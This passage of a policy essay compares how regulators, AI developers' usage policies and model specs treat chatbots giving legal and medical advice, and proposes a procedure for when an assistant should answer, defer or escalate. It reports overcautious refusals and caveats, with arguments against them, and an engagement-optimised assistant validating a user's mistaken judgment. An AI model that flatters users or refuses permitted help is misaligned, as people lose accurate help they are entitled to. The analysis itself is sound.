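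The amendment's other change, the "joint interpretation agreement", may be more useful to a legal service. In such an agreement, a company, the AI office and the relevant regulator formally clarify how existing law applies to a particular product. The court could use one to settle in advance whether a chatbot practises law when it tells a tenant that her answer is due on 12 March. The developer would not have to guess, and the agreement would not exempt other chatbots.

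The court could also impose conditions like Doctronic's. A lawyer might check the first 250 eviction answers for each type of defence, and the chatbot might have to hand over any case in which the landlord had changed the locks. But if the court adopts its working group's draft rule, which would exempt legal software that carries certain notices, companies will have little reason to accept this much supervision.

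### The conditions side by side

| | Garfield | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Business debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court | Renewals of listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| **Excluded matters** | Proposing case law, acting for defendants | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes to treatment |
| **Human review** | The client approves each step, and solicitors answer for quality | Doctors check every renewal in advance, then every one afterwards, then a sample |
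| **Trigger for hand-over** | No specific trigger announced | Complexity, conflicting information, possible complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist |
| **Who is liable** | The firm, with named solicitors accountable to the SRA and insurance behind them | The company and its doctors, with insurance or self-insurance, but limited discipline for named prescribers |
| **Data reported** | No regular public reports announced | Monthly figures on decisions, doctors' agreement, complaints and known harm |

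A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT could meet several of these conditions. It could wait for the user's approval before sending anything, decline to propose case law, and refuse to help with controlled substances. It could also tell users where to complain, as Doctronic must before it discusses a prescription.

Handing users over to a professional is harder for a general assistant. It can recognise signs of mania and tell the user to call a doctor, but the user still has to find one. Doctronic can escalate cases because it has doctors ready to take them. To do the same, a general assistant would need lawyers, doctors and therapists licensed wherever its users live.

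Reviewing the first 250 cases of each kind would also be impractical for a product that answers questions on any subject. Covering just ten kinds of legal problem in each of the 50 states would take 125,000 reviews, and a new model might require repeating them. Doctronic's reviews are manageable because its software does one task with a fixed list of drugs.

Records are another difficulty for general assistants. Doctronic checks the patient's identity and last prescription, while a general assistant usually has to take the user's word for both. The assistant's developer also rarely learns whether a court accepted the tenant's answer or whether she kept her home, so it could report what the assistant said but not what happened in the case.

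The developer of a general assistant could choose to accept liability, buy insurance and name the professionals responsible. These steps are technically simple but would be expensive for a product with millions of users and no limit on what they ask. Garfield also runs on a large language model, according to Dechert, so the technology does not prevent a general assistant from qualifying. Garfield could get approval because its founders built a law firm around the model and limited it to one kind of claim.

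## What do AI developers' policies say about licensed advice, and what do assistants do?

Regulators wrote the conditions for Garfield and Doctronic to fit products that do one job. Companies that make general assistants write most of their own rules, in two kinds of document. A usage policy is part of the contract with customers, and the company can suspend people who break it. The other kind describes how the model should reply. OpenAI calls this document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its own a constitution. OpenAI (2025) trains its models to follow the Model Spec but acknowledges that they "do not yet fully reflect" it.

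The two kinds of rule can conflict. A tenant may get an answer about her eviction notice from a general chatbot, but a charity that used the same model to give her the same answer would need a lawyer to check it.

### OpenAI's rule for customers

In late 2025 OpenAI brought in a usage policy, dated 29 October, that banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A rumour then spread online that ChatGPT would no longer help with medical and legal questions, but The Decoder reported that its behaviour had not changed. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on medical AI, said that ChatGPT was no replacement for expert advice but could still help people understand legal and medical topics.

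A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October already contains the restriction. According to The Decoder, older versions had similar warnings that did not mention licences. This weakens Nippon's claim that OpenAI first prohibited tailored legal advice that October.

The 2025 wording left it unclear who was providing the advice. It would plainly cover a neighbour who used ChatGPT to advise a tenant. A tenant asking about her own case was receiving advice rather than providing it, though a strict reader might have said she was using the service to have advice provided. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes terms like these as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. That protection is limited because a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Graciela Dela Torre's acceptance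 of OpenAI's terms when she used ChatGPT did not bind Nippon.

OpenAI has since replaced the clause. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give "others" tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule applies to a charity that builds an eviction chatbot on OpenAI's model. It now clearly doesn't apply to the tenant asking about her own notice. It apparently doesn't apply to the neighbour either, because he is passing on a reply rather than offering a tool, although state law may still forbid him to advise her.

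OpenAI also offers a tool, ChatGPT, that gives people tailored advice. This does not break its own policy, because the policy binds customers. But a customer who launched a close copy of ChatGPT for tenants would need to involve a lawyer, although OpenAI does not involve one when ChatGPT advises its users.

The clause also depends on local law, because it covers only advice that "requires a license". In England anyone may give legal advice to a tenant, so a chatbot could tell a tenant which defence to raise without breaching the rule. In Texas, software that carries the required notice does not count as practising law. The same chatbot could therefore comply with OpenAI's policy in Houston and break it in Chicago. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". It might mean checking every reply, as Doctronic's doctors did at first, or overseeing the quality of the whole service, which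 is enough in Colorado.

Two other rules apply whether or not the advice needs a licence. Customers may not "state or imply" that the AI holds professional credentials, a rule similar to California's law on health care titles. They also may not automate high-stakes steps in areas such as law, medicine and housing without human review. An AI agent that filed a tenant's answer with the court by itself would break that rule. The reviewer must be human but doesn't have to be a lawyer, so the tenant could presumably read and approve the answer herself, as Garfield's clients do.

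### Anthropic's rule for customers

Anthropic's policy relies less on licensing law and instead describes the work itself. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the latest version, in force since 12 November 2026, replaces the 2025 version's seven broad high-risk areas with 11 specific ones. Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

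Anthropic's *Usage Policy* counts three kinds of legal work as high risk: advising someone on their rights, obligations or liability, advising them what to do in a specific legal matter, and preparing legal documents for them to sign or file. A "qualified person" with the authority to change the work must review it properly before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it.

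A qualified person needs relevant training or experience, but needs a licence only where the law requires one. An experienced housing adviser without a law degree could therefore review a chatbot's advice in England. Upsolve's trained volunteers could not do so in New York, because the law there reserves that work for lawyers.

The exceptions closely follow the distinctions that American courts have drawn. They cover explaining what a law says without applying it to the individual's circumstances, applying a fixed rule or formula without judgment, and carrying out a decision that a person has already made. The last is roughly what the scrivener rule allows a typist to do. The table applies the policies to the five replies that a tenant with an eviction notice might get from a chatbot built by a charity.

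| Reply | Does Anthropic require a qualified reviewer? | Does OpenAI's licensed-advice clause apply in England? |
|---|---|---|
| **General rule:** tenants have limited time | No | No |
| **Local deadline:** ten days in this county | No | No |
| **Her own deadline:** 12 March | Probably not, if counting the days takes no judgment | No |
| **Which defence to raise** | Yes | No |
| **Finished answer, ready to file** | Yes, unless she made every choice herself | Possibly, because preparing some court documents is reserved work |

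Another exception allows a model to help someone understand advice that a qualified person has already given, as long as it adds no high-risk recommendation of its own. In Dela Torre's case, a rule like this would have covered explaining her lawyer's letter about the release, but not telling her that the lawyer was wrong and drafting a motion to reopen the case.

Anthropic's medical definition includes interpreting a person's symptoms "to triage", which means deciding how urgently the person needs care. Taken literally, this would require a company's chatbot to wait for a clinician before telling a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. The company could instead give him the general information that such pain can be an emergency, but that warning is less direct. The policy is more sensible about insurers and public agencies, which can pay a claim or grant a benefit in full without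 human review because a mistake in someone's favour does them little harm. Anthropic makes no similar exception for advice to seek urgent help.

It is also unclear how the review requirement applies to someone using Claude for her own problem. An archived version of the policy addressed the requirement to businesses that gave advice to consumers. Anthropic explained in a 2025 update that the requirements covered consumer-facing outputs but not dealings between businesses. The current policy applies to "anyone" who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation, and its definition of users includes individuals on Anthropic's own app. But the tenant is not recommending anything to anyone, and it would be absurd to require her to hire a lawyer before reading Claude's reply. The sensible reading is that the requirement still protects people who get advice from someone using Claude.

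### Google's narrower ban

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy has no general requirement for a professional to review personal advice. It prohibits misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health and law when the aim is to deceive. It also prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk areas unless a human supervises them. The first prohibition is a holding-out rule, much like Alaska's, so a chatbot that made no deceptive claims of expertise could choose a tenant's defence without breaching it. The second would matter more to a landlord who used AI to decide which tenants to evict.

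### Rules for the model's replies

Usage policies govern what customers may build with a model, while the model's training determines the answers a tenant reads. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule from the February 2025 Model Spec called "Provide information without giving regulated advice". The rule draws the same distinction between information and advice that courts do, and it is just as difficult to apply to a conversation.

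OpenAI gives the rule "developer" authority. The Model Spec ranks instructions in five levels, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that can be implicitly overridden by context. Developers, meaning the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, can explicitly override a developer-level default, but users cannot. A charity could therefore instruct the model to recommend defences, and the model should comply. The usage policy would still require the charity to involve a lawyer. That contractual requirement, rather than the model, is then supposed to prevent unsupervised advice, and OpenAI can enforce it only if it notices a breach.

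The instruction to ask clarifying questions is only a guideline, the lowest level of instruction. A tenant who wants a quick answer might override it just by sounding hurried, even though the date her papers arrived could decide the case. That ranking makes sense for a request to write a poem, but in legal advice, asking for a missing fact often matters more than avoiding a recommendation.

OpenAI's aims for its Model Spec include protecting the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. That aim is reasonable, but a reply that protects OpenAI may not help the user. For example, a vague suggestion to consult a lawyer is unlikely to get OpenAI sued, but it does little for someone legal aid has turned away.

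OpenAI has been moving away from such replies. Its *Model Release Notes* record a change in September 2025 from refusals to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. In March 2026 the company adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". In August it added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

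Anthropic objects more openly to caution for its own sake. Its constitution, published in January 2026, treats excessive refusal as having real downsides, not as a safe default. Anthropic wants Claude not to refuse because of unlikely harms or add needless caveats. It values frank advice fitted to a person's situation, and asks Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes recognising the limits of its expertise. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should tell people what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

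That approach fits badly with Anthropic's own rule for business customers. If a charity puts Claude in an eviction app, someone qualified must check its personal advice before the tenant sees it. If the tenant opens Anthropic's app instead, Claude's training encourages it to give her tailored help straight away. Both rules are defensible, because a business that advertises legal help invites people to rely on it, and Anthropic cannot supervise every business that uses its model. But as a result, a small charity with specialist knowledge has to arrange a qualified review that the general chatbot does not need. Ash's maker made a similar complaint about the Illinois therapy law.

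Anthropic's terms make consumers responsible for what they submit and for the actions they direct Claude to take. In a law firm, the professional who gives the advice carries much of that responsibility.

### What assistants do with legal questions

More than half of the chatbot replies in Escher and colleagues' audit counted as unauthorized practice, so the models often did what OpenAI's rule on regulated advice prohibits for its own models. A reply can break that rule without being wrong or harmful.

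The specialist lawyers' complaint about missing facts is more troubling. A model that guesses when a tenant's papers arrived may confidently give her the wrong deadline. Failing to ask for missing facts therefore seems at least as serious a problem as answering too much, though the lawyers read too few conversations to show how common it is.

OpenAI has started to measure this kind of gap itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the company's models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can show whether a model obeys the rule on regulated advice, but a model could obey it perfectly and still leave users worse off. Measuring the effect on users requires evidence about people's decisions, and medical researchers have collected much more of it than legal researchers have.

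### Does the assistant recognise an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested how it judged the urgency of 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms, and collected 960 replies.

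ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice tended to become less urgent when friends or relatives minimised the symptoms. Its crisis messages for suicidal patients appeared inconsistently, and less reliably when the patient had a method in mind than when the patient had described none.

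The last finding is especially worrying because a model given a simple escalation rule, such as "refer suicidal users to a crisis line", may still miss the people in most danger.

The 52% comes from cases the researchers chose for their difficulty, so it is not a failure rate for all of ChatGPT Health's users. The 16 versions of each case are not independent tests, so a few hard emergencies could have a large effect on the total. Written cases also cannot show what a real patient would have said next. OpenAI has released several models since, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the rate may well have changed.

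Legal problems can be emergencies too. A tenant whose landlord is changing the locks needs help that day, while a dispute over her deposit can usually wait. ChatGPT Health's results suggest that an AI legal assistant might recognize the emergency if she uses the word "lockout", but miss it if she mentions only that her key has stopped working. A developer would have to test less obvious descriptions like this one, because success with obvious cases is little evidence that the assistant will recognize the others.

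### Does it ask for what is missing?

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging each reply, such as whether it recommended emergency care or asked about a relevant symptom. Another model uses these criteria to award or deduct points. Some conversations in the emergency category are not emergencies, so a model cannot get full marks by telling everyone to go to hospital.

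The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 60% overall, and GPT-4o scored 32%. Models were generally better at emergency referrals than at seeking missing context. The lawyers in Escher and colleagues' audit, which used a different method, also found models weak at seeking missing context.

The scores are now old, and OpenAI retired o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026. On a harder set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, no model scored above 32% at first, and GPT-5 reached 46% three months later. But a higher score means only that a model's replies satisfy more of the doctors' criteria. The conversations were already written, so the test doesn't measure whether a person would answer the model's question or follow its advice.

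### What happens when real people use it

In a randomised study from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, chatbot models from different companies. A control group used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine.

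| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| **Models given the full scenario** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using a model** | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Many left out important details, and some received good suggestions but did not act on them. The same models did well when they had all the details, so their knowledge of conditions was not the main obstacle.

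These models are also old, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A newer model may ask better questions or explain itself more clearly, but greater medical knowledge alone would not have closed a gap of about 60 percentage points. The participants were acting out scenarios, whereas someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to do so.

The study implies that bar exams and other tests of legal knowledge don't show whether a model will ask for the facts it needs, because they supply every relevant fact, already sorted. A tenant may not mention her housing subsidy because she doesn't know that it changes her rights. If the assistant never asks about it, it can apply the law correctly to the facts she gave and still give her the wrong advice.

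### The disappearing disclaimer

Many proposed rules for legal software rely on notices, but models have largely stopped adding them to medical answers. Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave several generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions). They searched the replies for phrases warning that the model was not a doctor or that its answer did not replace medical advice. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

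In the first version of its rule on regulated advice, from 2024, OpenAI asked models to keep any disclaimer concise and recommend professional help. Sharma and colleagues' figures cover several companies, so they do not measure compliance with OpenAI's rule. But they suggest that warnings had almost disappeared across the industry before OpenAI set out to reduce caveats in March 2026.

It is harder to say whether users lost much, because the researchers measured whether a warning was present, not what effect it had. People may ignore a sentence they have seen hundreds of times. A phrase search also misses replies such as "see a doctor today because this mole has changed", which is more useful than a standard disclaimer. But the study undermines the common assumption that general chatbots constantly tell people to ask a professional.

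The decline also matters legally, because the Texas exemption and Utah's draft rule both depend on telling users that the software is no substitute for a lawyer. A company cannot count on a model to include that notice in its replies, so it would have to put it in the interface. Anthropic requires businesses to tell users of consumer chatbots that they are talking to AI, either in the interface or at the start of each session. That disclosure would not satisfy Texas or Utah, because a user who knows she is talking to software may still believe it is as good as a lawyer.

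### What legal experts wanted instead

Developers' policies mostly sort requests by topic and list law and medicine as restricted. In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...*, Cheong and colleagues (2024) started from particular requests instead. In workshops, they showed 20 legal experts realistic questions that people might ask a chatbot, then asked what a suitable reply would be and which facts would change their minds. The method imitates how lawyers reason from one case to the next.

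The experts' reasons fell into four groups:

- who the user is and how the user behaves
- the nature of the question, including its facts and stakes
- what the AI system can do
- the wider effects on society

This work is an early source for the view that a question's facts, its stakes and the person asking matter more than its topic. A landlord's lawyer and a tenant may ask the same question about notice periods, but the same answer is riskier for the tenant, who, unlike the lawyer, may not be able to check it. Questions about a $40 parking fine and about deportation are both legal questions, but few people would want them answered with the same caution.

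The experts generally preferred replies that helped users find relevant information and work out what to ask, rather than replies that gave a definite legal judgment. They worried about unauthorized practice, confidentiality and who would be liable for bad advice. Neither a flat refusal nor an immediate answer based on guesses would give users the kind of help the experts wanted.

Twenty experts cannot represent their whole profession, and lawyers have an interest in keeping legal judgments for lawyers. The experts also assessed what a reply should contain, not whether it left anyone better off. A tenant with a deadline tomorrow may not have time to take a list of good questions to a lawyer. The experts' view also depended partly on what AI could do in 2024, so by their own reasoning, more direct answers would be acceptable from a system shown to give them reliably.

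## When should an assistant answer, refuse, defer or escalate?

Developers have to decide how far an assistant should go when a tenant uploads her eviction notice. One option is to follow the distinction in licensing law, so that the assistant explains the law but never applies it to the user's case. Anthropic leaned toward this in 2023, when it instructed Claude to pick the reply that least gave the impression of specific legal advice, and to suggest a lawyer instead. It dropped that instruction in January 2026. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave replies amounting to unauthorized practice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The models differ in other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large suggests that developers can choose how far an assistant goes.

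### The case against copying the licensing line

General explanations leave the hardest part to the user. A tenant who learns that landlords must give proper notice still has to work out which notice period applies to her, count the days and decide what to write on the form. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) examined about 3,850 legal questions that people had asked a language model and found that they often mainly wanted advice. Only 129 of the questions combined the facts of a case, a clear request for advice and an open-ended question. An assistant will therefore rarely get a complete request, and it has to ask for what is missing.

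An assistant that gives only general information withholds the most from people who have no lawyer. A landlord who has one can ask the lawyer to apply the same information to his case. According to Bednarz and colleagues, more than 100 million Americans earn too much for legal aid but cannot afford a lawyer. To give every household with a legal need even some help, each American lawyer would have to do more than 900 hours of unpaid work a year, up from about 30. Many people also do not realise that their problem is a legal one. An assistant can tell them that it is only by applying the law to their facts, which the licensing line would prevent.

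Courts have sometimes relaxed bans on unlicensed help when people had no other source of help. In *Johnson v. Avery* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on prisoners helping one another with legal work because the state offered no real alternative. Bednarz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software, and *Re-Regulating UPL in an Age of AI* (2024) questions whether blocking such help serves the goals of the licensing rules. Prisoners are an extreme case because they cannot leave to look for a lawyer, but anyone who wants an assistant to refuse to help should still be able to say where the user will get help instead.

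### The case for keeping it

A user who gets bad advice from an assistant has none of the protections that come with a lawyer's licence. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), two lawyers from the firm Brown Rudnick argue that AI companies "free ride on the discipline and discretion of the legal industry". Escher and colleagues add that people generally cannot sue an unlicensed adviser for legal malpractice, because such a claim depends on a lawyer-client relationship. Malpractice insurance is a less reliable protection. Bednarz and colleagues report that only Oregon and Idaho require lawyers to carry it, so clients elsewhere may have a lawyer without it.

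The specialist lawyers who reviewed Escher and colleagues' test conversations also found failures of process. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale of their house, several models suggested options such as filing for bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer objected that an adviser should first find out whether the owners could afford the house and whether a delay would help them, for example by giving them time to sell it for more. In a personal injury case, a model suggested threatening to report an insurer to the state. The reviewer said lawyers may not make such threats, which might count as extortion.

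People may follow a language model's legal advice more readily than a lawyer's. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) describes three experiments with 288 participants in all. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the model's than on the lawyer's. They could often tell the two apart when asked to, so not knowing the source may not fully explain the difference.

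People who consult a chatbot may also lack the confidentiality they would have with a lawyer. One chatbot in the audit asked an immigrant about overstayed visas, arrests and past deportations, information a lawyer could not freely disclose. Courts disagree about whether an opponent can obtain such conversations. The Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform contrasts two federal rulings from 2026. A New York court held that a litigant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, while a Michigan court treated a plaintiff's use of ChatGPT as part of her own thinking, which her opponents could not demand to see.

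These are good reasons to want a careful process and someone who answers for mistakes, but weaker reasons to withhold every personal answer, because a refusal does not give the tenant a loyal, insured adviser. The missing protections matter most when a mistake would be permanent and nobody would notice it in time, so an assistant should be most cautious in those cases, whether or not a court would call its reply legal advice.

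### Seven features that should change the reply

Existing rules and approvals already use features that say more about risk than the licensing line does.

| Feature | Where it already matters | What should change in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **How specific the request is** | Courts use it to separate information from advice | A general question gets the general rule. A personal question gets the rule applied to the user's facts, once the assistant has asked for any that could change the result |
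| **Whether the user can undo the step** | Colorado expects providers to warn users who might lose legal rights | The assistant says what the user could lose before it discusses how to go ahead |
| **Whether a deadline is running** | Utah's sandbox counts a failure to exercise legal rights as a harm | The date comes first, with the simplest step that protects the user's position |
| **Whether the user already has a professional** | Anthropic lets its customers' products explain a qualified person's advice without further review | The assistant explains that advice and suggests questions, but does not overrule it |
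| **Whether the assistant advises or acts** | OpenAI requires its customers to have a human review high-stakes automated steps | The assistant shows the user exactly what it will file, sign or send, and waits |
| **Whether anyone can check the answer** | Garfield, the English debt-recovery firm, may not let its software propose case law | The assistant shows its source and working, and leaves out any authority it cannot verify |
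| **Who is accountable** | Named solicitors answer for Garfield's work | A supervised service can pass the matter to its own staff. An unsupervised assistant says that no professional has reviewed the reply |

In most cases, whether an assistant should defer depends on whether a mistake could be reversed and whether the user can check the answer. Counting the tenant's ten days is personal advice, and she could lose her home if the count is wrong. But she can confirm the date with the court clerk, so the assistant should give it. Moving out in exchange for having her debt cancelled would be just as permanent, and she cannot look up whether she should do it. The assistant should set out the considerations and defer that decision to a lawyer or housing adviser. It can recommend steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking the landlord for a copy of the lease.

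### The procedure

An assistant could apply these features in the following order:

1. **Deal with danger.** If someone's life, safety or home is at risk today, escalate. Say whom to contact and how, and keep helping until the user gets through.
2. **Find the deadline.** Give the date, show the calculation and name the simplest step that keeps the user's options open.
3. **Ask for missing facts.** Ask only for facts that could change the answer, including where the user lives and whether a professional is already involved. If time is short, give a conditional answer instead of waiting.
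4. **Answer.** Apply the rule to the user's facts, cite the source and mention other realistic options, including ones the user did not ask about.
5. **Defer any decision that is both uncertain and hard to undo.** Name the decision, say who could help make it and explain what to do if the user cannot reach that person.
6. **Get approval before acting.** Show the user the exact document, message or payment and explain its effect. Approval of one document does not cover the next.
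7. **Refuse what remains off limits.** Decline to deceive a court, sign as someone else or use a power that nobody behind the service holds, such as the power to prescribe. Explain the refusal and carry on with the rest.

An assistant should mention any danger or deadline first, because a worried user may stop reading. It should leave refusal until last, when it can usually see which small part of the request it has to decline.

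The legal experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops would probably have stopped before the fourth step, although those who used AI regularly were more open to tailored replies. Some compared an assistant's follow-up questions to a law firm's first call with a client. The questions come before the answer here because these experts worried about missing facts.

Courts in many American states would probably consider the fourth step legal advice. A developer who follows the procedure there takes a legal risk unless the state has an exemption like Texas's or a policy like Colorado's. The procedure is a proposal for what a good reply should contain, and following it does not make the reply lawful.

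### Testing it on four requests

#### The eviction notice

Bednarz and colleagues ask regulators to consider three tools that read an eviction notice. The first only identifies the document, the second also explains the legal process step by step, and the third recommends how a particular tenant should respond. Suppose the tenant received court papers on 2 March and has ten days to answer. Under the procedure, the assistant should recommend how she should respond.

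The assistant should first tell the tenant that her answer is due on 12 March and that she should confirm the date with the court clerk. If two ways of counting give different dates, it should use the earlier one. It should then ask how the papers arrived, whether she has a housing subsidy and whether she has paid any of the rent. If her notice was too short, it should say so, cite the rule and draft an answer that raises that defence. It should leave the decision about moving out to her and a housing adviser, but tell her to file the answer by 12 March even if she hasn't found an adviser.

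A tenant facing eviction may miss the deadline and lose without a hearing if the assistant is too cautious. An overconfident assistant may overlook a stronger defence or overstate how long she has to respond. Filing a defence that turns out to be wrong is often less damaging than filing no answer, so the assistant should lean towards helping her file. Colorado's policy generally excludes matters that could lead to imprisonment but makes an exception for eviction cases, so a supervised service could offer this help there.

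#### The signed release

Someone who already has a professional's answer needs help understanding and testing it. For example, a user might upload a letter in which her lawyer says that the release she signed ends her case, and ask whether he is gaslighting her. Graciela Dela Torre allegedly asked the same question about her lawyer before ChatGPT helped her try to reopen her case against Nippon.

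The assistant should explain that a release usually gives up the right to sue again, and that regretting a settlement is not normally enough to undo it. It should ask what has changed since she signed. Evidence that the other side lied would matter, as would a claim that someone had her sign a blank page. It should warn her that filing a motion could breach the settlement and leave her owing money. It should draft questions for her lawyer and suggest that a different lawyer read the release soon, in case a time limit applies. If her complaint is about her lawyer, it should explain how to report him or sue for malpractice. It should not tell her that he is manipulating her, because one letter is not enough evidence of that.

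Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that an assistant optimised for engagement may validate a judgment that deserves questioning. In this case, agreeing with the user could lose her a settlement and leave her opponent with months of legal fees. Always siding with the lawyer is risky too, because some lawyers pressure their clients, and a user with a real claim may have no other way of finding out. A second opinion is worth its cost here because the decision is hard to reverse and she cannot easily check it herself.

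#### The prescription renewal

A patient has three blood pressure tablets left and asks an assistant to renew the prescription. A general assistant has no authority to prescribe, so it has to refuse the renewal. It should still ask which drug she takes, when she will run out and whether she has new symptoms. It can then draft a message to her doctor's office and tell her to ask her pharmacist today about a short emergency supply. If she mentions chest pain or fainting, it should escalate before it discusses the prescription.

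In Utah, Doctronic's software could go further and approve the renewal, because it can check the request against a pharmacy record and doctors are responsible for the result.

She may miss doses if the software is too cautious, as doctors sometimes found it in Doctronic's pilot, or keep taking a dose that her kidneys can no longer handle if it is not cautious enough. Most patients who run out of medication can still reach a pharmacist, so a general assistant's refusal does less harm here than in an eviction case, provided the assistant explains what to do next.

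#### The court filing

A man being sued over a debt asks an AI agent with access to his computer to file his answer tonight. Under Utah's rules, preparing or filing court documents for another person is legal practice. The state lets licensed paralegals sign and file approved forms for clients in some eviction, family and small debt cases. An agent has no such licence, so it should prepare the answer and the man should file it himself.

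The agent should draft the answer, check that every case it cites exists and list the factual statements that only he can confirm. It should then show him the finished document and explain the effect of filing it, and he should sign it himself. If the court's system allows it, the agent can upload the approved version and save the receipt. Showing him each statement before he signs is meant to prevent a repeat of *Reynoso*, in which bankruptcy software added a false sworn statement in the customer's name.

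A general instruction to "file whatever I need" should not count as approval. Experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops noted that a legal client can often act on advice immediately, while medical treatment usually requires another professional. With an agent, the user doesn't even get a pause to decide whether to act. If a judge has already rejected a similar motion, the agent should tell the user before drafting another.

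If the agent refuses to use the court's website, the man may not work out how to upload his finished answer before midnight, but an agent that files without asking may admit the debt on his behalf. If he stops replying, the agent should alert him in every way it can but not file. Users will sometimes lose their cases because of this rule, which is a reason to ask for approval as early as possible.

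### Objections

Many companies rely on disclaimers instead. The software company SixFifty, for example, tells users that its service is not legal advice, that AI makes mistakes and that no attorney-client privilege applies. The legal design researcher Margaret Hagan has predicted that many people will rely too heavily on AI explanations of the law even after repeated warnings. Placing "This is not legal advice" above a completed answer form probably won't change what a user does. A notice can still be useful if it tells her something she can act on, such as "Don't type anything here that you would not want your landlord's lawyer to read."

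Others will object that deferring to a lawyer does little for someone who cannot afford one. Escher and colleagues found that 81% of replies referred the user to a lawyer or another outside source of help, but only 61.5% did so firmly. Referrals became less common after the first turn for 22 of the 23 models, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. Repeating the same advice in every reply would be tiresome, but later turns are often when the assistant drafts the document the user will file. A referral at that point should address a specific decision.

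Suppose 100 eligible tenants follow an assistant's advice to contact legal aid. At current rates, the offices would turn away about 49 of them. Those 49 would be no better prepared than before if the assistant had said nothing else, but they could still file on time if it had already helped them draft an answer and deferred only the settlement decision. The experts consulted by Cheong and colleagues thought that advice should reflect the money, time and transport a user has. A referral might therefore suggest a tenants' union, a court help desk or, in Utah, a licensed paralegal.

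Because laws differ by state, the assistant needs to know which state's eviction law applies, and the developer needs to know what that state allows software to say. Asking for the user's location solves the first problem. In Escher and colleagues' tests, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often when the user had named a location, with a median increase of 4.4 percentage points. Their benchmark counts this increase as worse behaviour, although an answer based on the right state's law should be more useful.

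Product settings are a better way to solve the second problem than asking the model to interpret licensing law during a conversation. If a state forbids the assistant to choose a defence for a user, the assistant should tell her that the law sets this limit. It could then show her a public guide, like the California courts' page that matches each defence to the boxes on the form.

Liability can make all of this unattractive to companies. A tenant who gets a wrong deadline may sue, but one who gets no answer almost certainly won't, so a cautious company will refuse too often. Thomson Reuters has published a proposal to reduce that pressure by judging tools on the harm they cause. It includes safe harbours for responsible providers and liability for fraud, negligence or false advertising. Under a negligence rule, a company that had asked the right questions and tested its system would have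 a reasonable defence. It would still have little reason to care about the people it refused, so regulators would need to measure refusals as well as mistakes.

### Who could answer for an assistant that has no licence?

Reformers have proposed several ways to replace the protections that come with a professional's licence. Each of them fills a different gap.

A **safe harbour** protects a provider from prosecution if it meets set conditions. It addresses the legal uncertainty that Markovich (2025), in *Scaling Justice*, blames for discouraging useful tools. Markovich argues that consumer protection and product liability law already guard against harm. That is true of some harms, but if a safe harbour required only a notice, a tenant who could not afford to sue would have a legal claim and no practical way to use it. Requiring providers to report errors and compensate small losses without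 a lawsuit would help more than a notice.

A **duty of loyalty** would require someone to put the user's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents as digital fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone who must act for another person's benefit, as a doctor must for a patient. Lange places the duty on the developer instead, since the developer controls how the assistant behaves, and describes four obligations:

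- **Loyalty:** do not put the company's interests above the user's.
- **Care:** find out what harm the system is causing, and act on it.
- **Good faith:** change the system only for purposes consistent with what users reasonably expect.
- **Candour:** tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

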